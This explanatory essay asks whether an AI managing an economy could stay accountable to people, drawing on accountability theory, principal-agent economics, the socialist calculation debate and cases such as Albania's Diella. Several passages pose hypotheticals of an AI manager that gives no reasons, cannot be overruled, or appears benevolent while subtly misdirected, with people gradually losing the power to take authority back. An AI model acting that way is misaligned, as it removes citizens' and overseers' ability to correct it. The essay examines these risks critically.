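# Could an AI that manages the economy on humanity's behalf stay accountable to people?

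## What would it mean for an AI to manage the economy and still answer to people?

An AI manager of an economy is one or more AI systems with authority to make economic decisions for a population. It might control a single policy tool, such as the interest rate, or allocate most of a country's resources, deciding, for example, which firms get loans, where new power stations go, and who gets fuel in a shortage. Market economies leave most such decisions to prices and private owners and give a few to public bodies such as central banks. Under central planning, the system of the Soviet Union and its allies, one authority directed production and investment.

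Critics of central planning mainly complained that planners lacked the knowledge they needed, and that the people who lived with the results could neither correct nor dismiss the planners. A capable AI might ease the first problem, but capability alone does nothing about the second. The problem is hardest when the AI manager means well, in that it pursues the good of the people it serves, as best it can work that out, and has no interest in enriching itself or its makers. People clearly should be able to check a hostile or corrupt manager, but it is less clear whether they could check a kind and very able one, and why they would want to.

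### Four levels of delegation

Delegation means that people with the authority to make a decision let someone else make it for them, on terms they can in principle revoke. They can delegate a little to an AI or a great deal.

At the lowest level, the AI advises and people decide. The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved such a system on 2 September 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that 32 AI assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, review practice abroad, give ministers recommendations and follow up on how officials carry out the decisions. Advice can still shift power, because whoever prepares the information narrows what the decision-maker sees. The European Central Bank already uses AI to collect, clean and analyse data, and Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks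 use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who remains accountable for the judgements that follow. A committee member who votes based on a forecast that nobody in the room could reconstruct may be making the decision in little more than a formal sense.

One level up, people choose the goal and the AI chooses the means. Suppose a parliament sets an inflation target of 2 per cent and lets an AI adjust the interest rate every month to reach it. The AI's mandate is the written statement of the target and of the powers it may use. Many central banks already work roughly this way. Economists say these banks have instrument independence without goal independence.

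A wider delegation lets the AI allocate resources directly. An interest rate applies to every borrower, whereas allocating resources means choosing which firm gets credit or which region waits for a railway. Albania has the nearest thing to a public example. In September 2025, its government named an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. Diella would award all public tenders, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). A commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, describes a more limited role. Diella helps to draft the terms of a tender, specify who may bid and set price limits, and a human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage before they become official.

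A year later, even this was mostly still planned. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to a September 2026 government release, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new purchasing system in which Diella would assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* records that people would still make the decisions and that the government was only then ready to start building the system. Diella, the minister that was to award every tender, is so far only planned as an adviser in procurement.

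At the highest level, the AI also chooses the goals. It would decide how much growth to trade for leisure, or how much consumption today to trade for a stable climate in 2100, and then act on its decision. No government has proposed this, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to it. Amodei expects that AI will in the long run become so cheap and so broadly effective that most people can no longer earn a living from their work. The arrangements he lists that might follow include a large universal basic income and "a capitalist economy of AI systems" that give out resources to humans, based on what the AI systems think it makes sense to reward. Their judgement would be "ultimately derived from human values", but the AI systems would decide what those values imply for each person's income.

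Amodei offers this as one guess among several, and adds that all of them have "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of iteration and experiment. In the same essay, he is "somewhat skeptical" that an AI could solve the calculation problem that defeated socialist planners, and thinks that governments should not hand over their economic policy even to an AI that could. The two passages are compatible, since a market of many AI systems differs from a ministry that defers to one. But someone living on what the AI systems give out may not feel the difference, and would still want to know where to take a complaint. The call for experiment also assumes that somebody outside the experiment can tell that it has failed and end it. In a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems have the maturity to wield the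 power that AI will bring.

In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a talk to the American Economic Association, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) traces AI through most of these levels, from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. A spreadsheet is a tool because it computes and a human decides. A credit score is advice that a human approves. In algorithmic trading and online ad pricing, the software is an agent because a human sets the objective and the software decides. An autonomous actor would interpret objectives or set them, and his only examples are "frontier AI systems" and, with a question mark, artificial general intelligence. He thinks that the world is moving rapidly from advisers to agents, and that economists have barely begun to think about agents and autonomous actors. His examples of agents come from private business. Public authorities seem to be moving more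 slowly, since the Emirati and Albanian systems both leave the final decision to people, at least on paper.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For instance, the president of the European Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, provided that this is also a majority of all members. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an institution is accountable, because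 in everyday politics the word covers almost anything good that a government might do.

Neither openness nor consultation meets this test, though both can pass for accountability. Publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Consultation comes before a decision and does not involve justification, judgement or consequences. An AI manager could publish every decision it made, and poll every citizen beforehand, and still be unaccountable in Bovens's sense if no institution had the standing to question it and act on the answers.

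Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens is among those who include consequences, and he argues that the mere possibility of a sanction distinguishes an account someone owes from information they choose to give. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results.

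This part of the definition is harder to apply to an AI. Fines, public disgrace and the end of a career matter to a human official, but it is far from obvious that they would matter to software. However, Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions among the possible consequences, and that power does not depend on the actor fearing anything. An accountable AI manager must therefore explain itself, and people must be able to correct its decisions and take back its authority. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, the one that works through explanation and judgement, so an off switch alone would be a different form of control. Without an account of the AI's conduct, people with an off switch could stop it at any time but would not know when they should.

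Accountability has little to do with whether the manager is good. Imagine a country short of heating oil in a hard winter. An AI distributes the oil with the sole aim of keeping as many people as possible warm and alive. It gives no reasons and hears no appeals, and no law lets anyone overrule it. In one mountain district it underestimates how many houses burn oil, and the families there go cold with nobody to tell. Across the border, a fuel minister does the same job and quietly favours companies that belong to friends. The minister has to appear before a parliamentary committee every month. The committee asks for the delivery records, discovers the favouritism, reverses the worst of the contracts and forces the minister out in February. The minister had worse motives than the AI but was accountable. Defenders of accountability have to admit that the AI may well have kept more people warm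 that winter. But the first country had no way to find out about the mountain district and correct the mistake.

Bovens later named this distinction in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. People use "accountability" to mean both a virtue, which is a positive quality in officials and organisations, and a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. Benevolence, even when sincere, is a virtue. It cannot replace the mechanism, though it may leave the mechanism with less to do.

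How much a manager's good intentions reduce the need for accountability depends on what accountability is for, and Bovens finds three purposes in the literature. The first is to prevent the abuse and concentration of power, which matters much less if the manager is certain to mean well. The second is to make public bodies learn by confronting them with the results of their policies. The cold houses show that a benevolent manager needs this as much as any other. The third is democratic control: voters lend authority to representatives, who lend some of it to ministers, who lend some of that to officials and agencies, and each must answer to whoever lent them the authority. Good intentions at the end of that chain do not give voters this control.

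### What remains of the principal–agent problem

Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder. The builder knows things about the walls that the homeowner doesn't (hidden knowledge). The homeowner is at work when the builder pours the concrete and can't see how carefully it is done (hidden action). The builder wants to finish early, while the homeowner wants a house that stands (differing aims). The problem comes from the combination of these three conditions. If their aims were identical, the builder would use this private knowledge for the homeowner's benefit, and nobody would need to watch the concrete being poured. A benevolent AI might therefore seem to remove the problem entirely.

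*Post-AGI Economies* gives a compact way to test that conclusion.

 

The model in *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, gives each AI delegate *d* an objective *U*, which scores possible outcomes, and compares it with *W*, the welfare of the person for whom the delegate acts. The difference between the two is the agency cost:

$$D(d) = U_d - W_{\pi(d)}$$

Here π(*d*) stands for the principal whom *d* serves. Suppose an AI can fund only one of two projects. It scores a railway at 10 and a set of rural clinics at 8, but their true values to the people concerned are 6 and 9. The divergence *D* is then +4 for the railway and −1 for the clinics. The AI builds the railway, and people get 3 fewer units of welfare than the clinics would have given them. An equal error on both projects would have done no harm, because the clinics would still have scored higher. The AI may choose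 the worse project even if it sincerely tries to estimate *W*.

An AI with good intentions would not want to cheat, but it could still make mistakes, and its principals would be no better informed. The citizens in the example see the railway but not the scores, and they may be unable to tell a wrong estimate of their welfare from a correct one they do not yet understand. Hidden knowledge probably becomes a bigger problem as the AI becomes more capable, since people delegate to a very capable AI because it can work out things they cannot. Hidden action becomes a different problem, because people need not worry that the AI is idling, but if they cannot see what it did, they cannot tell a mistake from bad luck.

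Assuming that the AI is benevolent tends to hide another difficulty. Citizens would have to infer its intentions from its conduct, and because it would know and do things they can't see, a benevolent manager and a subtly misdirected one could look alike for years.

An AI that manages the economy would have a whole population as its principal, with conflicting interests. Korinek separates direct alignment, in which an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it serves society's. A recommendation engine that keeps users engaged but polarises them does well on direct alignment and badly on social alignment. Korinek proposes better engineering for failures of direct alignment and better institutions for failures of social alignment. Even perfect alignment with the ministry that operates it would do little to ensure that an AI manager serves the population. One AI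 may also pass work to another, so *Post-AGI Economies* keeps track of both the agent that directly assigned the work and the person ultimately served. For a forum, this is a familiar difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people have handled a policy, outsiders struggle to establish who should answer for it.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives some reason to think that a theory made for builders and civil servants also applies to software. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, which is how economists already model people. The paper also cautions that AI agents differ from that model in fundamental ways. The theory is a fair guide to where delegation goes wrong, but a less certain guide to how to keep an AI doing what people want.

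### Three separate questions

Whether an AI manager could stay accountable depends on three separate questions. The first is whether it could know enough to manage the economy. This is the old dispute over economic planning, now applied to an AI. If it could not know enough, people would have little reason to delegate to it.

The second is whether people could judge and correct what it did. An AI might distribute heating oil very well and still leave a parliamentary committee unable to tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

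The third is whether people could keep the power to correct the AI. A parliament might have that power when it first delegates the work, with open records, a clear law and officials able to take the work back. Twenty years later, it could be unable to take the work back even though the law hadn't changed, because the officials who knew how to distribute the oil had retired.

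## Why did central planning fail?

The Soviet Union gave central planning its longest trial, from the late 1920s to 1991, and for decades the results looked good. Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that the Soviet economy was one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century until about 1970. Planners could direct steel, coal and labour to a few priorities. They did much worse at supplying consumer goods, and growth slowed in the 1970s.

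Explanations of the failure often conflate four causes. Planners may have been unable to do the arithmetic in time (a computation problem). They may have used the wrong numbers because the facts were scattered among millions of people (a knowledge problem). Factory managers may have had reasons to hide what they knew, or to meet their targets in ways that helped nobody (an incentive problem). And when the results were bad, nobody outside the planning system could make the planners change course (a correction problem). A faster computer would help with the arithmetic but not with the lack of correction, so anyone who wants an AI to manage an economy needs to know which of these problems caused the failure.

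### Mises, Lange and the missing prices

The modern debate began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), an essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises accepted that a socialist state could know what people wanted, keep money, and let people trade the consumer goods they were allotted. But because the state would own every machine, mine and mill, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices.

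Mises gives the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery to build. Unless planners can express all of these in a common unit, they cannot tell whether the railway would save more than it uses up. They could still order it built, but they would be relying on "vague estimates". Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without such calculation by repeating what the market had last arrived at. Real economies change constantly, so the planners would have to guess again after each change.

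Mises wrote that rational economic activity was impossible under socialism, and economists have argued since about how literally to take him. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, thinks he is best read as claiming that planning without prices would be so wasteful that it might not keep a dense population alive. Denis accepts that planners need prices for capital goods. But he searched Mises's main texts for an argument that only private owners can generate those prices, and found only the assertion. He argues that prices might form without private property if separate public bodies each controlled their own resources and could trade them.

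The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already tried to show how a socialist state could find such prices. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he proposed that the state own the factories while households still choose what to buy. A central planning board sets a price for every input, at first more or less at random. Factory managers must produce at the lowest cost they can, and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of any material that runs short and lowers the price of any that piles up. After enough rounds, supply matches demand. The board finds the right prices by trial and error, as a market does, so it never needs to solve the economy's equations.

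Many economists thought that Lange had won. Denis quotes a 1948 survey in which Abram Bergson finds Mises's argument, on at least one reading, "without much force". But Lange's scheme relies on managers obeying the two rules when nobody can easily check whether they do. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, pressed this point in 1940. Jacek Kochanowicz, in an introduction to Mises's essay, summarises the objection. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, the board would need a great many inspectors to compare the manager's costs with those of methods the manager had never tried.

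### Kantorovich's shadow prices

Meanwhile, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found that prices could be calculated from a planning problem itself. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (Boldyrev, 2024) describes how engineers from a plywood trust asked him in 1938 how to get the most output from their machines. Kantorovich saw that many other problems had the same form, from reducing scrap to routing freight. The usual mathematics would have required solving thousands or even millions of systems of equations for a single problem. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1939) presented a much shorter method.

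In one of his examples, seven machines of three types make the two parts of a product. If every machine divides its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the workshop turns out 77 complete products. If each type of machine concentrates on the part it is relatively better at, the workshop turns out 86, which is 11 per cent more, without any new equipment or labour.

A smaller example shows where the prices come from. Suppose a planner can make ploughs and pumps. A plough takes one unit of fuel and one of labour, and is worth 3. A pump takes two units of fuel and one of labour, and is worth 5. There are 10 units of fuel and 7 of labour. With *x* ploughs and *y* pumps, the problem is:

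$$\text{maximise } 3x + 5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + 2y \le 10, \quad x + y \le 7, \quad x, y \ge 0$$

The best plan uses up both resources, with 4 ploughs and 3 pumps, worth 27. With one more unit of fuel, the best plan would be 3 ploughs and 4 pumps, worth 29. With one more unit of labour instead, it would be 6 ploughs and 2 pumps, worth 28. A scarce resource's shadow price is the amount by which one more unit of it would improve the best achievable result, so the shadow price of fuel is 2 and that of labour is 1.

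They work much as market prices do. At these prices, a plough costs 2 + 1 = 3 to make and a pump costs 4 + 1 = 5, exactly what each is worth. If an engineer proposes a lamp that needs one unit of fuel and two of labour, it would cost 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner should make it only if it is worth more than 4. The planner can judge the lamp without reworking the whole plan, which is the kind of calculation Mises wanted for the railway.

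Mises came close to Kantorovich's idea in 1920. He accepted that planners might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, and objected only that they could not express such values in a common unit. He was wrong on that narrow point, because Kantorovich's method prices fuel and labour in the same unit, by what each adds to the total that the plan is meant to maximise.

But the planner needs the right numbers. Suppose farmers would really get 6 from each plough rather than 3. The plan of 4 ploughs and 3 pumps then yields 39, while 7 ploughs and no pumps would yield 42. The shadow prices are wrong as well. At the true values some fuel is left over, so an extra unit of fuel is worth nothing, while an extra unit of labour is worth 6. A planner who trusted the old prices would save fuel and waste labour throughout the economy. Small errors may do no harm, since the original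 plan stays the best one as long as a plough is worth between 2.5 and 5. But nothing in the arithmetic warns the planner that the true value lies outside that range. (Who should decide what a plough is worth is a separate question, about the choice of goals.)

### Hayek and the scattered facts

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has all the data needed to find the best use of resources, because the facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of separate people. This is known as the knowledge problem. Hayek accepted that if someone did have all the data, finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic, and that even a single all-knowing mind would have to attach a numerical index, much like a shadow price, to each scarce resource.

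Hayek had local, practical facts in mind. A planning board can hire experts, who may well have the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper knows which cargo vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle on Thursdays. Such facts matter as much as a better technique, and they go out of date quickly. Some are also tacit, meaning that people use them without being able to put them fully into words.

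Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. They only need to know that tin has become scarcer relative to the other things they use.

Hayek also explained why reports to the centre would not do the same job. To compile statistics, a planner has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine whether a particular choice is right. Soviet planners faced this problem. Alec Nove estimated in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983) that Soviet industry made about 12 million distinct products, while the planners worked with some 48,000 categories, an average of 250 products per category. A plan could therefore specify how many million pairs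 of shoes to make without ensuring that they would fit the people who needed them.

In 1967, Lange wrote that if he were answering Hayek again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He argued that the market was an old-fashioned computing device that was slow, prone to cycles and liable to make some people poorer before prices reached the right level. He still saw a use for markets where the equations were too big for any computer, and he wanted to keep markets for consumer goods. For long-term investment, he thought planners with computers would do better than markets, because today's prices are a poor guide to an economy that the investment itself will change.

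Lange's last point is a good one, and Hayek's 1945 essay does not really answer it. But the rest of Lange's reply is about how to solve the equations and takes the numbers that go into them as given. Computation did severely limit Soviet planners. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a fully detailed and balanced plan for a single year. Computation is less of a limit now, and *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the debate on the ground that computing theory and technology had both advanced. The claim that AI could also gather the scattered knowledge is newer.

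### Two networks that tested little

In 1962, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a computer network to Soviet leaders that would manage the whole economy, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. In the design, as Benjamin Peters describes it in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), thousands of local computer centres would send factory data to a few hundred regional centres, which would connect to a main centre in Moscow. Glushkov expected the network to cost at least 20 billion roubles and to repay that several times over. The price alarmed the leadership. In Peters's account, rivalry between ministries hurt the proposal as much as the price did, because a shared network would have moved information, and with it power, from one ministry to another. In 1970, the Politburo refused to fund the full plan, and the ministries built separate systems that could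 not exchange data.

Chile's version was smaller and got further. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the industries it was nationalising. The project, described in Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), was called Cybersyn. It linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of typewriters that sent messages over telephone-like lines. Factories sent daily figures, such as output and absenteeism, and a program on a mainframe computer checked them for unusual changes. The program alerted the factory first and passed the problem upwards only if the factory did not solve it in time. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex lines to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and to direct the trucks still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended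 the project.

Neither the Soviet network nor Cybersyn is good evidence about computerised planning, though both sides cite them. The Soviet network never ran. Cybersyn monitored some of the state's factories but did not calculate a plan for the economy. It had less than two years, in a country with soaring inflation and a hostile opposition. Its telex lines helped most during the strike, when people on the spot reported facts that officials lacked and others acted on them within hours, which is consistent with Hayek's views as well as Beer's.

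### How managers met their targets

Kantorovich noted in 1939 that a Soviet enterprise had to fulfil its plan for every kind of product, not just in total value or tonnage. In practice, the total often mattered most. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured their output in tonnes. Steel mills with targets in tonnes had the same reason to roll their sheets too thick. The managers knew what customers wanted, but their bonuses depended on meeting the plan.

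Meat deliveries in the province of Ryazan show what this could do on a larger scale. Yoram Gorlizki reconstructed the affair in *Scandal in Riazan* (2013). The provincial party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised that in 1959 the province would triple its meat deliveries to the state, to 150,000 tonnes. By December, the province had reached the figure and Larionov had received one of the country's highest honours. Leaders in Moscow knew the reported tonnage, but not that officials had reached it by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, taking animals from households and buying meat in other provinces. In 1960, deliveries collapsed to about 30,000 tonnes, and Larionov killed himself.

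Managers also hid what their factories could do. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed managers and engineers who had left the Soviet Union. He found that managers understated their capacity, asked for more materials than they needed and kept spare workers on the payroll, a margin they called "insurance". This made sense because planners usually based next year's target on this year's output. Economists call this practice the ratchet effect, since targets went up easily and rarely came down.

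Suppose a factory has a target of 100 but could make 120. If it makes 120, the manager earns a bonus now, but next year's target rises to 120, and one broken machine could then mean losing the bonus. If it makes 102, the manager still earns a bonus and keeps most of the spare capacity in reserve. The planners then record the factory's capacity as about 102, so even the best plan computed with Kantorovich's method is based on the wrong capacity.

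Factory managers have a reason to hide capacity even from a well-meaning planner. Last year's output is good evidence of what a factory can do, so the planner would want to use it to set the next target. To remove the manager's reason to hide capacity, the planner would have to promise not to act on some of the best information available, and keep that promise when hospitals are short of supplies.

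The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a related weakness in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). He argued that firms under socialism had a "soft budget constraint", meaning they could expect the state to cover their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher prices rather than let them close. Managers therefore cared little what their inputs cost and always wanted more of them, which helped to cause the chronic shortages. Kornai and Ágnes Matits examined the accounts of Hungary's state firms from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found almost no relation between a firm's profit before taxes and subsidies and its profit after them.

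Even perfect prices would do little in Lange's scheme if firms didn't suffer for ignoring them. Kornai attributed much of the state's willingness to rescue failing firms to paternalism: the state looked after its firms as a parent looks after children. A benevolent planner would therefore find it hard to close a factory that supports a whole town, and the managers would know that. The same problem arises outside socialism when governments rescue large banks.

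### When nobody could correct the planners

All three of these failures get worse if people cannot safely point them out. Soviet economics had been lively in the 1920s. Boldyrev recounts that the state broke up Nikolai Kondratiev's research institute in 1928 and persecuted Kondratiev and many colleagues, and that within about a decade most of the survivors had stopped doing economics. Later, secrecy and censorship kept even the planners' own economists from studying how planning worked. Some of them hid their advice, such as to centralise less, in abstract mathematics. *Linear Programming and Kantorovich Spaces* says that Kantorovich tried "almost in vain" to bring modern methods to the country's economic managers. Western economists had used his ideas more freely than Soviet planners had, and he won a Nobel Prize for them in 1975.

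China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest failure of a planned economy. Estimates of the deaths run from 16.5 million to 45 million, nearly all of them in the countryside, where people grew the food. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared compared grain production and death rates across provinces and over several decades. They also compared counties, using the 1990 census to count how many people born in the famine years were still alive, since a small surviving generation suggests a severe famine. They found that death rates in the famine were higher in places that produced more grain per person, a pattern that did not appear in other years.

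Their explanation is the state's rule for collecting grain. Officials set each region's deliveries in advance, based on the harvest they expected, and took a larger share from more productive regions. They did not reduce the deliveries when the harvest fell short. Suppose two regions of equal population expect to harvest 200 and 120 units of grain per person. The state plans to leave everyone 100, so it demands 100 per person from the first region and 20 from the second. Both harvests then come in 15 per cent below expectations, at 170 and 102. After making its deliveries, the first region has 70 per person left and the second has 82. If people need 75 to survive, people in the more productive region starve, even though the two regions together have kept enough for everyone.

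Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Other causes, including officials who exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, could account for the rest. The researchers argue that the government used the rule because it could not quickly find out how the harvest had gone in each place and had reason to distrust local reports. If deliveries had depended on reported harvests, every region would have had a reason to report a bad one. An inflexible rule prevented that kind of cheating, but it also meant that a true report of hunger did not reduce the amount a region had to deliver.

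The economist Amartya Sen has long stressed the political causes of famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argued that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Governments can usually prevent famines at modest cost, by paying for public works or moving grain, and rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong reason to do so. India had a famine in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, but has had none on that scale since independence. A free press also tells the government what is happening. Near the height of China's famine, according to Sen, the Chinese leadership believed that it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. The leadership had also made it dangerous to speak openly. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the government's economic campaign in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed Peng and started a purge of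 others who had voiced doubts, and the policies that had caused the hunger continued.

Sen's claim that elections and a free press rule out famine has met serious objections. Olivier Rubin pointed in 2009 to hunger crises under elected governments, in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a government must function to count as a democracy, and a defender could dismiss any counterexample by tightening those definitions. It is also hard to separate the effect of elections from the effects of things that tend to come with them, such as higher incomes, better roads and larger grain stocks. The weaker claim, that elections and a free press make famine much less likely, survives these objections better.

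Sen added another qualification in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more extra deaths, compared with China's, every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine had. India's newspapers and opposition parties could ruin a government over a famine, because famines are sudden and visible. Ordinary malnutrition and poor health care made few headlines, and Indian governments that did little about them kept winning elections.

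## Could a capable AI gather and use the knowledge that planners lacked?

Soviet planners knew a factory's capacity mainly from what its managers chose to report. An AI manager could also use card payments, delivery records, satellite images and sensors on machines, and could update its picture of the economy every minute. Supporters of AI planning conclude that the knowledge problem was caused by the limits of twentieth-century technology. Critics reply that some of the knowledge an economy needs isn't in any record because nobody has it yet.

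### When headquarters should decide

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that an AI could gather and use the knowledge planners lacked. They ask when a headquarters should own local businesses and when the local managers should. In one of their examples, a chain of cafés, no contract can specify how hard a manager should work to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The manager's effort therefore depends on how much the manager expects to receive when the two sides later divide the proceeds. A manager who owns the café is in a stronger bargaining position, because they could carry on without headquarters if the two sides fell out.

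In a chain of two cafés, the answer depends mainly on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, an hour spent learning local tastes is worth 50 per cent more under joint direction. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager could still get without headquarters.

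The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. Suppose a little extra effort is worth *v* when one manager works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward from that partnership is λ*v*/6. If the manager owns the café, the reward is *v*/6, plus α*v*/2 for what the manager could earn alone. (The manager also earns something from all three parties working together, but that is the same in both cases.) Central ownership therefore gives the manager more reason to work hard if

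$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Headquarters itself always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total above this threshold. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive to pass the threshold. Central ownership may also produce more below the threshold, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

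The result reverses if managers cannot hand over what they know. An oven is then useless to headquarters without the manager who knows what to bake in it, so owning both ovens brings no coordination gain and only takes away the manager's fallback. Local ownership therefore produces more however large λ is, a theorem that formalizes Hayek's argument.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI is removing this obstacle by making old records searchable, learning skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns in data that no person could list. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides some direct evidence from a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most, which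 suggests that the assistant had passed on some of what the best agents knew. If managers' knowledge can be passed on in this way, the model's first condition applies again, and central ownership does better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

Headquarters can also take in only so much. Suppose there are *N* similar businesses, and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Central ownership then wins if

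$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can process only two of them, but only about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Few businesses could become six times as productive through better coordination, but a gain of about a quarter is believable.

The threshold depends much more on the share of businesses that headquarters can process than on the total number of businesses. With α still at 0.2, the threshold would be 1.33 if headquarters could process nine million of ten million businesses, and 1.2 if it could process them all. This supports the case for a national planner, but it assumes that λ stays the same whichever businesses headquarters coordinates and however many there are, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

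The model is about which owners would get the most out of a set of businesses. It takes for granted that everyone agrees on what counts as output, so it cannot help a country choose between more cafés and more clinics. Its managers can bargain with headquarters, and under local ownership they can leave with the café, whereas citizens cannot easily leave a national plan. It also assumes that knowledge arrives at headquarters intact and true. Even a reader who accepts every step should conclude only that AI makes central direction more efficient than it used to be. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that it could concentrate political power.)

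### Evidence from shops

Their evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987. By 1991, its software was generating each store's orders, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

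Large chains have since taken over much of the trade. The four biggest American retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. Across the private sector, firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see these trends as early signs of what AI will do, though they add that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful systems.

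These cases show that software can take over decisions that once needed someone on site. They are weaker evidence about planning a whole economy. Walmart pays market prices for lorries, land and labour, so it can tell from those prices what others would pay for them. If its head office misjudges what people in Ohio want to eat, they shop elsewhere and the loss shows up in the accounts. Mrs. Fields lost money and closed dozens of stores in 1988, after expanding too fast. A national planner would have no competitors, so it could not detect its mistakes by losing customers to them.

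Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. AI systems learn best from common cases and can fail on rare ones, where a person on the spot may do better, though this advantage is probably shrinking. Distance also matters when decisions are urgent. A radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. AI agents would also face situations that nobody foresaw when writing their instructions, and might need the authority to act on their own. Laws may require human decisions, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy.

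### Beyond prices

Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, applied the argument to socialism in August 2026. INDEP, a network of supporters of democratic economic planning, quotes an extract from his article in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). In the extract, he suggests that AI might bring about the planned economy that many people dreamt of in the twentieth century, but that was "never remotely realistic — until now". He thinks AI could predict what each person wants and what each producer can make, and at what cost, in more detail than a price could convey.

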